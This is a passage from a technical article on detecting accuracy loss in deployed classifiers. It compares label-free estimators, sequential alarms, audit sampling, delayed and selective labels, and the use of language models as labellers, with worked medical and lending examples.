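The stronger guarantee delays the alarm by a few hundred cases here, far fewer than the tens of thousands that a single bettor or a running average can need. It makes sense when an alarm leads to a drastic step, such as taking the classifier out of use. If someone only labels and examines a few dozen recent X-rays after an alarm, limiting how often false alarms occur is usually enough, and the shorter delay matters more. The stronger guarantee also covers only the first alarm. If the hospital investigates, finds nothing wrong and restarts the monitor, the 5% chance of a false alarm starts again.

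## Can a fall in accuracy be detected without labels?

Monitors that count errors need the correct label soon after each prediction, and for many classifiers it isn't available. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and few hospitals can have a second doctor confirm every X-ray. Several methods instead estimate accuracy from the inputs and the model's outputs alone. They can work well, but only under assumptions that can't be confirmed from unlabelled data.

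### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose two hospitals use the same classifier and receive the same mix of X-rays, so P(X) is the same in both. In the first, the classifier is as accurate as ever. In the second, doctors have adopted a new definition of the disease, which changes P(Y|X) and makes many of the classifier's answers wrong. A monitor without labels receives the same images and predictions in both hospitals, so it raises an alarm with the same probability. If its false alarm rate is 5% in the first hospital, its power to detect the fall in accuracy in the second is also 5%.

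The problem remains even when the inputs have visibly changed. Suppose a classifier predicts a disease whenever a patient has a cough. At first, 10% of patients have the disease, and 90% of patients with the disease cough, as do 10% of those without it. Later, the share of patients with a cough rises from 18% to 34%. An outbreak could explain this, with more patients having the disease but its symptoms unchanged (label shift). The hospital could also have opened a cough clinic, which brings in more patients with a cough, but those patients are as likely to have the disease as before (covariate shift).

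| | Before | Outbreak | Cough clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a cough | 18% | 34% | 34% |
| Patients with the disease | 10% | 30% | 17.8% |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% | 17.8% |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the outbreak is benign and the clinic is harmful, but the unlabelled data is the same in both cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with two overlapping bell curves and proves that, for any classifier, a method that is right under label shift is wrong under covariate shift, and vice versa. More generally, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data without an assumption that determines P(Y|X) for that data.

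*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a version of this problem that resembles shortcut learning. A classifier can use either of two features, and no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data can show which one it should use, because the two possibilities differ only in the labels of the new data.

### Four ways to estimate accuracy

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) takes the model's probabilities at face value. Here it is for three patients:

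| Patient | Predicted probability of pneumonia | Prediction | Chance that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Pneumonia | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | Pneumonia | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | No pneumonia | 0.8 |

The expected number of correct predictions is 2.4 out of 3, so the estimated accuracy is 80%. The same figures give an estimate of sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the model identifies. The expected number of sick patients is 1.8 overall and 1.6 among the two patients with positive predictions, so the estimated sensitivity is 1.6/1.8, or 89%.

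According to *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), CBPE assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 70% of cases given a probability of 0.7 are positive, and that there is no concept shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that under concept shift, a model can remain confident in predictions that have become wrong.

CBPE can misestimate accuracy even when the model is calibrated on the reference data and there is no concept shift. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to two equally large groups of patients, of whom 90% and 70% are ill. The model is calibrated on average. If only the second group appears after deployment, CBPE still estimates 80% accuracy for these patients, although the true figure is 70%. Neural networks also tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, so CBPE usually overestimates accuracy.

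Difference of confidences (DoC) allows for some overconfidence. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts, and

estimated accuracy = reference accuracy + (average confidence in use − average confidence on reference data)

If a model was 90% accurate with an average confidence of 95%, and its average confidence falls to 89%, difference of confidences (DoC) estimates its accuracy at 84%. This assumes that the model is still overconfident by 5 points. If its accuracy has really fallen to 70%, it is now overconfident by 19 points, and DoC misses 14 points of the 20-point fall.

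Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, estimates the error rate by counting low-confidence cases instead of averaging confidence. It chooses a threshold so that the share of reference cases with confidence below it equals the reference error rate. For example, if the reference error rate was 10% and the least confident 10% of cases had confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 16% of new cases fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 16%. ATC requires the number of low-confidence cases to keep matching the number of errors, but those cases don't have to be the wrong ones, and the confidence values don't have to be accurate probabilities. If a shift makes the model more confident in its mistakes, fewer cases fall below the threshold, and ATC estimates a lower error rate even though accuracy has fallen.

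Importance weighting estimates the error rate from labelled reference cases, giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. In the cough example, patients with a cough have become 34/18 = 1.89 times as common and the others 66/82 = 0.80 times. The classifier's errors were healthy patients with a cough, who made up 9% of the reference data, and sick patients without one, who made up 1%, so the estimated error rate is 1.89 × 9% + 0.80 × 1% = 17.8%. This is right for the cough clinic but wrong for the outbreak, because the weights assume that P(Y|X) hasn't changed. The reference data must also include every kind of case that occurs in use. Miscalibration does no harm if the weights are computed from the inputs, but some versions, including the one that Garg and colleagues tested, compute them from the model's confidence. These versions assume that the model is right as often as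 before at each level of confidence.

In the marker example, a calibrated classifier that reads only the marker has a confidence of 80% on every image, before and after the wards move. The methods then give these estimates:

| Method | Estimated accuracy after the move |
|---|---|
| CBPE | 80% |
| DoC | 80% |
| ATC, breaking ties at random | 80% |
| Importance weighting by the model's confidence | 80% |
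| Importance weighting by marker and lungs | 50% |
| *True accuracy* | *50%* |

Importance weighting works if the inputs describe both the lungs and the marker. The weights raise the estimated error rate from 20% to 50%, so a monitor that compares this estimate with a tolerance would raise an alarm. The same weights would prevent WATCH from raising an alarm about this shift.

ATC can also detect a failing shortcut if the model relies partly on the proper features. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple model with one feature that always predicts the label and one shortcut. The model is right and confident when the two features agree. When they disagree, they partly cancel out, so its confidence is low and it is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong in half of these cases, and disagreements rise from 20% to 50% of all cases, the error rate rises from 10% to 25%, and so does the share of cases below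 the threshold. ATC's estimate is then exactly right, but this depends on the proper feature keeping its usual range of values. If the clearest cases of each class stop appearing, ATC overestimates accuracy.

### How accurate the estimates are

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many image and text datasets, measuring the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy. They first recalibrated all the models on reference data. On new versions of a 200-class set of photographs, ATC was then off by 1.5 points, while average confidence, DoC and importance weighting were off by about 8. Without recalibration, average confidence was off by 22 points. Every method did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of object. On one such dataset, ATC was off by 18 points and the other three by about 30.

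These methods all use one correction for all classes, a weakness that *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses. A model trained mostly on common classes tends to be overconfident when it predicts those and underconfident when it predicts rare ones. A single correction can make the average right but leave both groups wrong, so the estimate fails if the mix of classes changes. The paper's tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each predicted class, such as a separate threshold in the ATC version. It then averages the results of three estimators.

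The tests of MOVAL covered 197 shifts across three image tasks, including skin-lesion photographs from seven other institutions. Its accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. If its errors were roughly normally distributed, about one estimate in five would be off by more than 5 points. Its average errors were far larger for sensitivity (15.8 points) and for precision, the share of positive predictions that are right (24.1 points). The sensitivity estimates would therefore be of little use to a hospital that mainly wants to know how many sick patients its classifier misses.

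Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues chose a different combination of estimators for each task and measure. An owner with a new task has no labels from the new setting to guide that choice, so may get worse results. On a test set that contained only the two rarest classes, the separate corrections still left an average error of 21.7 points, down from 27.0. The researchers recommend MOVAL mainly for changes in equipment or imaging conditions, where the patients and the meaning of the labels stay the same. For more severe shifts, they advise checking the estimate against a small labelled sample.

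A second recent method, from *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), combines the classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions, and measures how well the classifier agrees with the combination. The method assumes covariate shift, and it can help only if CLIP correctly classifies some inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Its average error was 6.5 points, against 6.7 for the next-best method. Replacing CLIP with a different general model raised the error to 7.3 points, a larger change than the improvement over the next-best method.

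Slow shifts may be easier to track. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method that updates its performance estimate in small steps as the data changes, and tests it on school yearbook portraits from several decades, among other data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that this works only if the change is smooth, so it does not work for abrupt concept shifts.

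### Disagreement between models

Two models trained on the same data may agree on familiar cases but disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the training data doesn't determine the answer. Their rate of disagreement can therefore warn of a fall in accuracy. However, as Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, which disagreement can't reveal. For example, two networks that both learned to rely on the scanner marker would still agree after the wards moved, even when both were wrong.

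Detectron, which Tom Ginsberg and colleagues published in 2023, trains additional models to match the deployed model on the training data while disagreeing with it as much as possible on the new batch. It raises an alarm if the disagreement is greater than that reached by the same procedure on a batch of reference data. Detectron requires a new round of training during monitoring, which can be slow. It also requires the original training data, so using it may be impossible if that data is confidential.

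D3M, from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoids both requirements. It works in three steps:

1. **Train.** The classifier is a neural network with a Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer produces a normal distribution for each class's score instead of a single number. The classifier averages over these distributions and predicts the class with the highest average probability.
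2. **Calibrate.** D3M takes a random batch of held-out reference cases. It draws a set of scores for each case, turns them into probabilities and draws a label from those. The disagreement rate is the share of cases in which the drawn label differs from the classifier's prediction. D3M repeats this 5,000 times for the same batch and records the highest rate. It does this for 1,000 batches.
3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the highest disagreement rate for each new batch in the same way. For a 10% false alarm rate, it raises an alarm if the result is in the top 10% of the recorded values.

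D3M draws the label for each case separately. The scores can first be divided by a number called the temperature, which makes the labels more or less varied. At a temperature of 1, which the paper used for everything except tissue slides, the chance that a drawn label differs from the prediction is one minus the model's confidence. The highest disagreement rate then depends mostly on the average confidence in the batch. For 20 cases, it is typically 8 out of 20 if every case has a confidence of 90%, and 11 out of 20 if every case has a confidence of 80%. D3M is therefore close to a test of whether average confidence has fallen. In the marker example, confidence stays at 80%, so D3M would raise alarms no more often than before.

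The paper's guarantees apply to an idealised version that searches through all models about as accurate as the deployed one. They assume two classes and no concept shift. They also use a proxy for harm, counting a shift as harmful if some equally good model disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new data than on the reference data. The limit on false alarms therefore doesn't cover alarms caused by a shift towards unfamiliar cases that the classifier happens to get right.

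The paper's lemma on when the substitute implies real harm has a condition that no actual shift can meet. It requires the rate of disagreement between two models to rise by at least twice the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. Disagreement between two fixed models is an event, so its rate can't rise by more than that distance. The guarantee of high power also requires the highest disagreement rate among the equally good models to be greater on the new data. Otherwise the power is of the same order as the false alarm rate, however large the batch.

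The case for D3M is therefore mainly empirical. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested it on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. They trained a heart-disease model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. They also tested a CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-10.1, a set of similar but newly collected photographs, and a model that finds cancer in tissue slides (Camelyon17) on slides from another hospital. The table shows the power at a nominal false alarm rate of 10%.

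| Data | Method | 10 cases | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10.1 | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% | – | – |
| Camelyon17 | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% | – | – |

Both methods detected most of these shifts with 50 cases, while black box shift detection had detection rates of 46%, 12% and 87%. The classifier two-sample test detected the shift in the heart data 98% of the time, more often than either method, but detected the shift in CIFAR-10.1 only 4% of the time.

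D3M's figures are probably optimistic. The researchers chose its settings partly for high power on these same shifts, which an owner can't do for a failure that hasn't happened yet. They also repeated the training until ten runs had a false alarm rate below 10% on unused reference data, and counted only those runs. An owner can do the same, since this check needs no data from after the shift. Power still varied widely among the selected runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for the heart data at 50 cases.

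To test false alarms on a benign shift, they used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods up to 2021. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Performance fell, and every method, including D3M, detected the change. This was an easy test, because the death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one. The paper shows the alarm rates for both experiments only in charts. The half-year periods are its only real benign shift, so it gives little evidence of how often D3M would raise alarms on other harmless changes.

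### Sequential alarms without labels

D3M tests one batch at a time, so its false alarms accumulate over repeated checks. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's anytime-valid test of risk, replacing the true errors with estimates from a second model, which is trained on labelled reference cases to predict how wrong the first model will be. The second model only needs to rank cases roughly, because the monitor counts the cases whose predicted error exceeds a cutoff. They choose the cutoff on further labelled cases so that at most 20% of the flagged cases are ones the first model handled well.

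Suppose the error predictor flags 10 of every 100 reference cases, and 8 of those 10 are real errors. After deployment, it flags 25 of every 100 cases. If at most 2 of every 100 cases are still false flags, at least 23 must be errors. The monitor compares a cautious version of this figure with the 8 in 100 from the reference data and raises an alarm if the increase exceeds the tolerance.

The guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm only if false flags don't become more common. If 17 of the 25 points were false flags, the rate of flagged real errors would still be 8% and the alarm would be false. The guarantee also doesn't cover power, the chance of detecting a real fall in accuracy, because the method misses errors that the second model doesn't flag.

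Amoukou and colleagues tested a network trained on photographs of celebrities that did badly on blond men because of a spurious correlation. They gave it about 5,000 ordinary photographs, then mostly photographs of blond men. The error predictor was mediocre, with an R² of 0.35, but the monitor responded almost as it would have with true labels. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors was much slower to respond. The error predictor could learn about blond men because the labelled data included some that the network had misclassified. If the shortcut had never failed in the labelled data, the predictor could not have learned to predict these errors.

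Across thousands of artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, with models trained in one state and used in others, the monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The tolerance was zero, so some of the shifts it missed may have been too small to matter.

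*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled data. Such models are hard to monitor through their confidence, because some adjust by making their predictions more certain. The monitor flags cases where the model's confidence falls below a cutoff. After each update, it runs the new version on 1,000 labelled reference cases and chooses the cutoff that best separates right from wrong predictions on them.

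Their assumption is weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues. It allows false flags to become more common, provided that there are at least as many unflagged errors as additional false flags. In the example above, if false flags rose from 2% to 6% of cases, the estimated lower limit on the error rate would still be correct as long as unflagged errors made up at least 4% of cases.

The monitor was set to tolerate a 5-point rise in the error rate, with at most a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm. It raised no alarms on unchanged photographs, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. On photographs with severe added noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for all four adaptation methods tested. It also detected a model that had collapsed to predicting the same class for every image. Rerunning the model on labelled reference cases probably helped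 here, because a collapsed model is wrong about most of those too.

The assumption failed briefly at the start of some runs, and throughout the severe-noise test for a model that did not adapt and whose cutoff therefore never changed. For models that adapted only their last layer, low confidence was such a poor sign of error that the monitor missed severe shifts. Measuring how far each case was from the typical members of its predicted class worked better, but the researchers needed labels to discover this. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption also requires labelled data from deployment.

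## How should scarce labels be used?

Most owners can get some labels from deployment, either by waiting for outcomes or by having an expert examine a few cases. Outcomes cost nothing to collect, but they can arrive late, cover only some cases, or change because of the model's predictions.

### Late labels

How soon a label arrives often depends on what the label is. Suppose 48 of a bank's 1,000 two-year loans will default, at a rate of two a month. After six months, the bank has 12 labels, all of them defaults, because no borrower has finished repaying. The bank would estimate a default rate of 100% from these labels alone, or 1.2% if it counted all the other loans as repaid. The true rate is 4.8%. The bank can avoid both errors by comparing loans at the same age, such as the six-month default rates of this year's and last year's loans.

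Even then, the bank can't detect a failure before the outcomes appear. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. If the model starts failing at a hospital that discharges 100 patients a day, about 3,000 patients will leave before the first of them has a complete 30-day outcome.

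### Labels for only some cases

A lender can only learn whether applicants repay by lending to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the similar example of bail, where a court can only learn whether defendants reoffend by releasing them. In medicine, a test result can determine who gets the biopsy that would confirm it, a problem called verification bias.

Suppose a hospital orders a confirmatory test only for patients flagged by the classifier in the marker example, and the scanner's stamp then starts failing on half of its images.

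| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 100 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 80% | 80% |
| Sick patients missed | 100 | 300 |

Confirmatory tests still show that 80% of flagged patients are sick, although the classifier now misses three times as many sick patients. The labels from these tests therefore can't detect this failure, but a test on the model's outputs would, because the share of patients flagged falls from 50% to 25%. The labels would detect the original failure, in which the wards move, because the share of flagged patients who are sick then falls from 80% to 50%.

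Selective labels can also cause false alarms. According to *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), hidden labels can make P(Y|X) appear to have changed. For example, if a shortage of tests leads doctors to test only the flagged patients who look most ill, a larger share of the tests come back positive. When the shortage ends, the share falls again, and the classifier appears to have become worse.

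Some labels should go to a random sample of the cases that would otherwise get none. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) discuss software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, which UK rules currently forbid. Hospitals can usually audit reports by looking for discrepancies between readers, but not if no radiologist reads the image. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software classifies as normal. They expect voluntary error reports to be insufficient, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices.

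### Predictions that change the outcome

A correct warning can look false if someone acts on it. Suppose the readmission model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would return to hospital without extra care. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for 80 of them, chosen at random, which halves those patients' risk. About 24 of the 80 return, as do 12 of the other 20, so only 36% of the warnings appear correct. A monitor with a 60% baseline would raise an alarm because the follow-up care prevented readmissions.

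Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts death. If doctors treat patients less actively because the model predicts they will die, more of them may die, and the model will appear more accurate than it is.

One solution is to randomise who gets the treatment and weight each patient's outcome by the inverse of the probability of the assignment they received. In the example above, a flagged patient had a 1 in 5 chance of no follow-up, so each of the 20 patients without it counts five times. Their 12 readmissions become 60 out of 100, which is the correct figure. However, an estimate from 20 patients has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The more closely doctors follow the model, the fewer high-risk patients go untreated and the larger the weights become. Randomising may also be unethical if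 the treatment clearly helps.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid weights by monitoring only patients who received standard care. Overall accuracy among these patients would be misleading, because most of them are at low risk. Instead, the monitor checks whether patients with the same predicted risk still have bad outcomes as often as before. This is valid under either of two assumptions:

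- Among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment.
- Doctors do use information that the monitor lacks, but the resulting bias stays constant over time.

Even if one of these holds, the monitor can be slow to detect a change. In simulations where doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, it took much longer to detect one that mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of them remained untreated.

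The researchers also replayed the records of 2,434 surgical patients through a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The monitor, set to a 20% false alarm rate, raised an alarm in late 2020, although its statistic had begun to rise in May. A real shift is plausible because the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, but the replay can't establish the cause.

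The 2023 paper compared six monitors with a naive one that ignored the effect of follow-up, using simulations of the readmission model. The naive monitor was the fastest when the shift affected all patients, partly because the warnings had begun to look false before the shift. In other simulations it was among the slowest. The best of the six checked whether the predicted risks had become too extreme for any group of patients, which requires no inverse weights. Randomised data led to faster detection only if the shift affected patients who received follow-up. Every simulation contained a harmful shift, so the comparison doesn't show how many false alarms the naive monitor would raise.

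An owner may not know whether predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an experiment to find out and suggests repeating it because the answer may change.

### What a random audit costs

In a random audit, the owner picks recent cases at random and has an expert label all of them. This avoids selective labels, and the labels arrive as fast as the expert can work. To detect a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁ with a one-sided 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the audit needs about

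n = ( (1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) )²

labels. For a classifier that was 90% accurate, this gives:

| Accuracy falls to | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 88% | 1,470 |
| 89% | 5,730 |

At five minutes an image, 250 labels take a radiologist about 21 hours. In the marker example, where accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, fewer than 20 labels are enough to detect the drop.

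These figures apply only if the owner knows the original accuracy exactly. If the owner has to estimate it from an equally large sample, distinguishing 90% accuracy from 85% takes about 540 labels from each period. The figures are also for a single audit, so an owner who audits regularly needs a stricter threshold or an anytime-valid bound.

Sensitivity takes more labels to measure, because only sick patients count towards it. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% takes 250 sick patients. If one patient in ten is sick, finding them takes a random audit of 2,500 patients. Rare errors also take many labels to detect. Suppose 0.5% of the X-rays that software classifies as normal show disease. Detecting a rise to 1% would take about 1,600 labels, and an audit of 250 would find only one or two errors before the rise and two or three after it.

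### Choosing which cases to label

An audit can get more information from the same number of labels by choosing cases that are more likely to be errors. Suppose a classifier is confident on 80% of cases, with a 2% error rate, and unsure on the other 20%, with a 42% error rate. Its overall error rate is 10%. A random audit of 250 cases estimates this with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. Labeling 125 cases from each group instead reduces the standard error to 1.3 points, which would take about 505 labels in a random audit.

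The owner must then reweight the results, because unsure cases are overrepresented. Suppose the audit finds 3 errors among the confident cases and 52 among the unsure ones. The raw error rate is 55/250, or 22%. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of all cases:

0.8 × 3/125 + 0.2 × 52/125 = 10.2%

This is stratified sampling. Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual cases. The estimated error rate is the average of z × p/q, where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, p is the chance of drawing the case in a random audit, and q is the chance of drawing it in the actual audit. If the model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors, the estimate is noisier but still unbiased, provided that every case has some chance of selection.

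Labeling too few confident cases can make the error estimate much noisier, especially when a shortcut fails and the model makes confident mistakes. If the owner in the example above had taken only 25 of the 250 cases from the confident group, each error among those 25 would add 3.2 percentage points to the estimate. The standard error would be 2.3 points, worse than for a random audit. If the error rate among confident cases then rose from 2% to 12%, the standard error would be 5.2 points, compared with 2.4 for a random audit. Splitting the labels evenly between the two groups is safer when the owner doesn't know what kind of failure to expect.

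*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines stratified and importance sampling by dividing cases into groups and favouring likely errors within each group. The paper reports efficiency relative to random sampling, so a value of 2 means a random audit would need about twice as many labels.

| Data | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
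|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | – | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits (small set) | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| MNIST | 100 | about 1 | – | 8.97 |

The gain was largest on MNIST, where the classifier misclassified only 1% of the images and a random audit of 100 would find about one error. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did worse than a random audit, and adding the groups corrected this. The combined method was not the best on the smaller set of digits. The researchers also tried different settings for how strongly to favour likely errors, whereas a classifier's owner has to choose one before seeing the labels.

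Some methods label only the most uncertain cases. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* links each new case to similar cases from the previous period, and so on back to the labelled reference data. If the links lead to cases with conflicting labels, the estimate for the new case is uncertain. The method requests true labels only when the average uncertainty passes a threshold, and only for the cases that contribute most to it, so it needs few labels. However, the other cases have no chance of selection, so reweighting can't make the result unbiased. If all the links lead to the same wrong label, the estimate appears certain and the method doesn't request the true label.

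### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

The methods above use only the cases that an expert has labelled. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues also use the unlabelled ones. A second model, the labeller, supplies synthetic labels, and a few true labels correct its mistakes. The method repeats these steps:

1. Collect a few cases with true labels and a larger number without.
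2. Have the labeller label all of them, and count how often the deployed model disagrees with it. This is the synthetic error rate.
3. Estimate the deployed model's error rate as

   true error rate on labelled cases + η × (synthetic error rate on unlabelled cases − synthetic error rate on labelled cases)

   where η sets how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels.
4. Average the estimates since monitoring began and compute an anytime-valid lower bound for the average.
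5. Raise an alarm if this bound exceeds an upper bound on the reference error rate by more than the tolerance.

Suppose the deployed model is wrong about 12 of 100 labelled cases, and the labeller disagrees with it on 9 of those 100 and on 14% of the unlabelled cases. The labelled cases therefore seem to have been easier than average, and with η = 1 the estimate rises from 12% to 12 + (14 − 9) = 17%. A bad labeller doesn't bias the estimate, because the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution and the difference between the two disagreement rates, in brackets, therefore averages zero.

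A bad labeller can add noise, however, so the method adjusts η. The best value is

η = covariance of true and synthetic errors / ((1 + n/N) × variance of synthetic errors)

where n is the number of labelled cases per step and N the number of unlabelled ones. If the synthetic errors are unrelated to the true ones, η is 0 and the method uses only true labels. With 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step and a perfect labeller, η is 0.94 and the estimate is as precise as if all 16 cases had true labels. If the correlation between true and synthetic errors is 0.7, it is as precise as having 1.85 true labels per step. The method estimates η from the previous 60 steps only, because using the current step's labels could bias the result.

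Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise, using 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. A much deeper network trained on the same data supplied the synthetic labels. The average error rate since the start crossed the limit at step 600, but the current error rate had crossed it earlier because the noise kept increasing. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which used only the true labels, raised one at about step 800. The synthetic labels thus shortened the delay, measured from step 600, from about 200 steps to about 160. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor raised no alarm during the experiment.

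In a second test, the monitored model was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions. Harder questions were added from step 200, and the average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. Better labellers led to earlier alarms. With η adjusted, the average alarm came at step 450 for GPT-4.1 and step 509 for the weakest labeller, a model with 3 billion parameters. With η fixed at 1, the weakest labeller's average was step 528, almost no improvement over true labels alone.

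The gains are modest partly because the new estimate can range from −η to 1 + η, while an ordinary error rate lies between 0 and 1. The anytime-valid bound has to allow for this wider range, which cancels some of the benefit of the extra data.

The tests also allowed a total error level of 0.25, with 0.2 for the error rate in use and 0.05 for the reference error rate. The guarantee therefore permits up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for a monitor whose alarms may lead to a model being withdrawn. In the paper's approximation for a failure present from the start, the delay is proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the part allotted to the error rate in use. Reducing δ from 0.2 to 0.025 would make the delay about 2.3 times as long if the other settings stayed the same. The actual false alarm rate may be lower than the guarantee allows. It stayed below a target of 15%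 in a separate run of the language-model test without a harmful shift.

The guarantee requires true labels from a random sample of each step's cases, so it doesn't hold if only flagged patients are tested. If true labels are available only at some steps, the paper's extension uses the label-free bound for the other steps, and so relies on that bound's assumption about unflagged errors.

### Language models as labellers

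A language model can produce labels from text that experts have already written. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system by Coombs and colleagues that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an image classifier's predictions. Staff then inspect the cases where the two differ.

Language models can be good at checking existing labels. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), GPT-5.4 labelled 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 abnormalities, and its labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the general disagreements and sided with GPT-5.4 in 72.

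But even a small labelling error rate can distort a monitor. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a perfect classifier for a disease that affects 10% of patients. If the labeller finds all 100 sick patients in a group of 1,000 but also labels 10% of the 900 healthy patients as sick, it produces 190 positive labels. The classifier flags only the 100 real cases, so its sensitivity appears to be 100/190, or 53%.

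This need not cause an alarm if the labeller made the same mistakes in the reference period. But the distortion depends on how common the disease is. If 20% of patients are sick, the same calculation gives an apparent sensitivity of 71%. When an outbreak ends and the rate returns to 10%, sensitivity appears to fall by 18 points, although neither the classifier nor the labeller has changed.

The reports themselves may also be incomplete. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compared report-derived labels for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) with expert readings of the images. Agreement was close to zero, mainly because the reports often didn't mention the condition, so even a language model that extracted the information in every report perfectly would produce the wrong labels.

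Labellers can change over time too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends using a fixed set of cases to detect changes in the behaviour of a model that judges clinical outputs. These cases may not resemble current patients, so clinicians should also review outputs from new cases, including outputs that the model accepted.

Human labels may also drift if the people who provide them can see the model's answers. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* measured agreement between radiologists and AI over three months at two groups of UK hospitals. Agreement was stable at one group and rose at the other, and the study suggests the rise may reflect automation. But the study ran the AI on past images to simulate deployment, so the rise may have another cause. Auditors can avoid this kind of drift by labelling cases before they see the model's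 prediction.

The most serious problem arises when the labeller and the classifier make the same mistakes, because the classifier can then look better than it is. Chavoshi and colleagues consider a disease that affects 30% of patients, a classifier that is correct for 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones, and a labeller that is correct for 90% of each. By their formula, the classifier's apparent sensitivity can be anywhere from 62% to 91%, depending on how far the errors overlap. (The paper gives 82% as the upper limit, but its calculation divides by the number of patients the classifier flags instead of the number the labeller flags.)

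If the labeller in the marker example also relies on the marker, the synthetic error rate is 0% before and after the wards move. A monitor that uses only synthetic labels would therefore report perfect accuracy and miss the failure.

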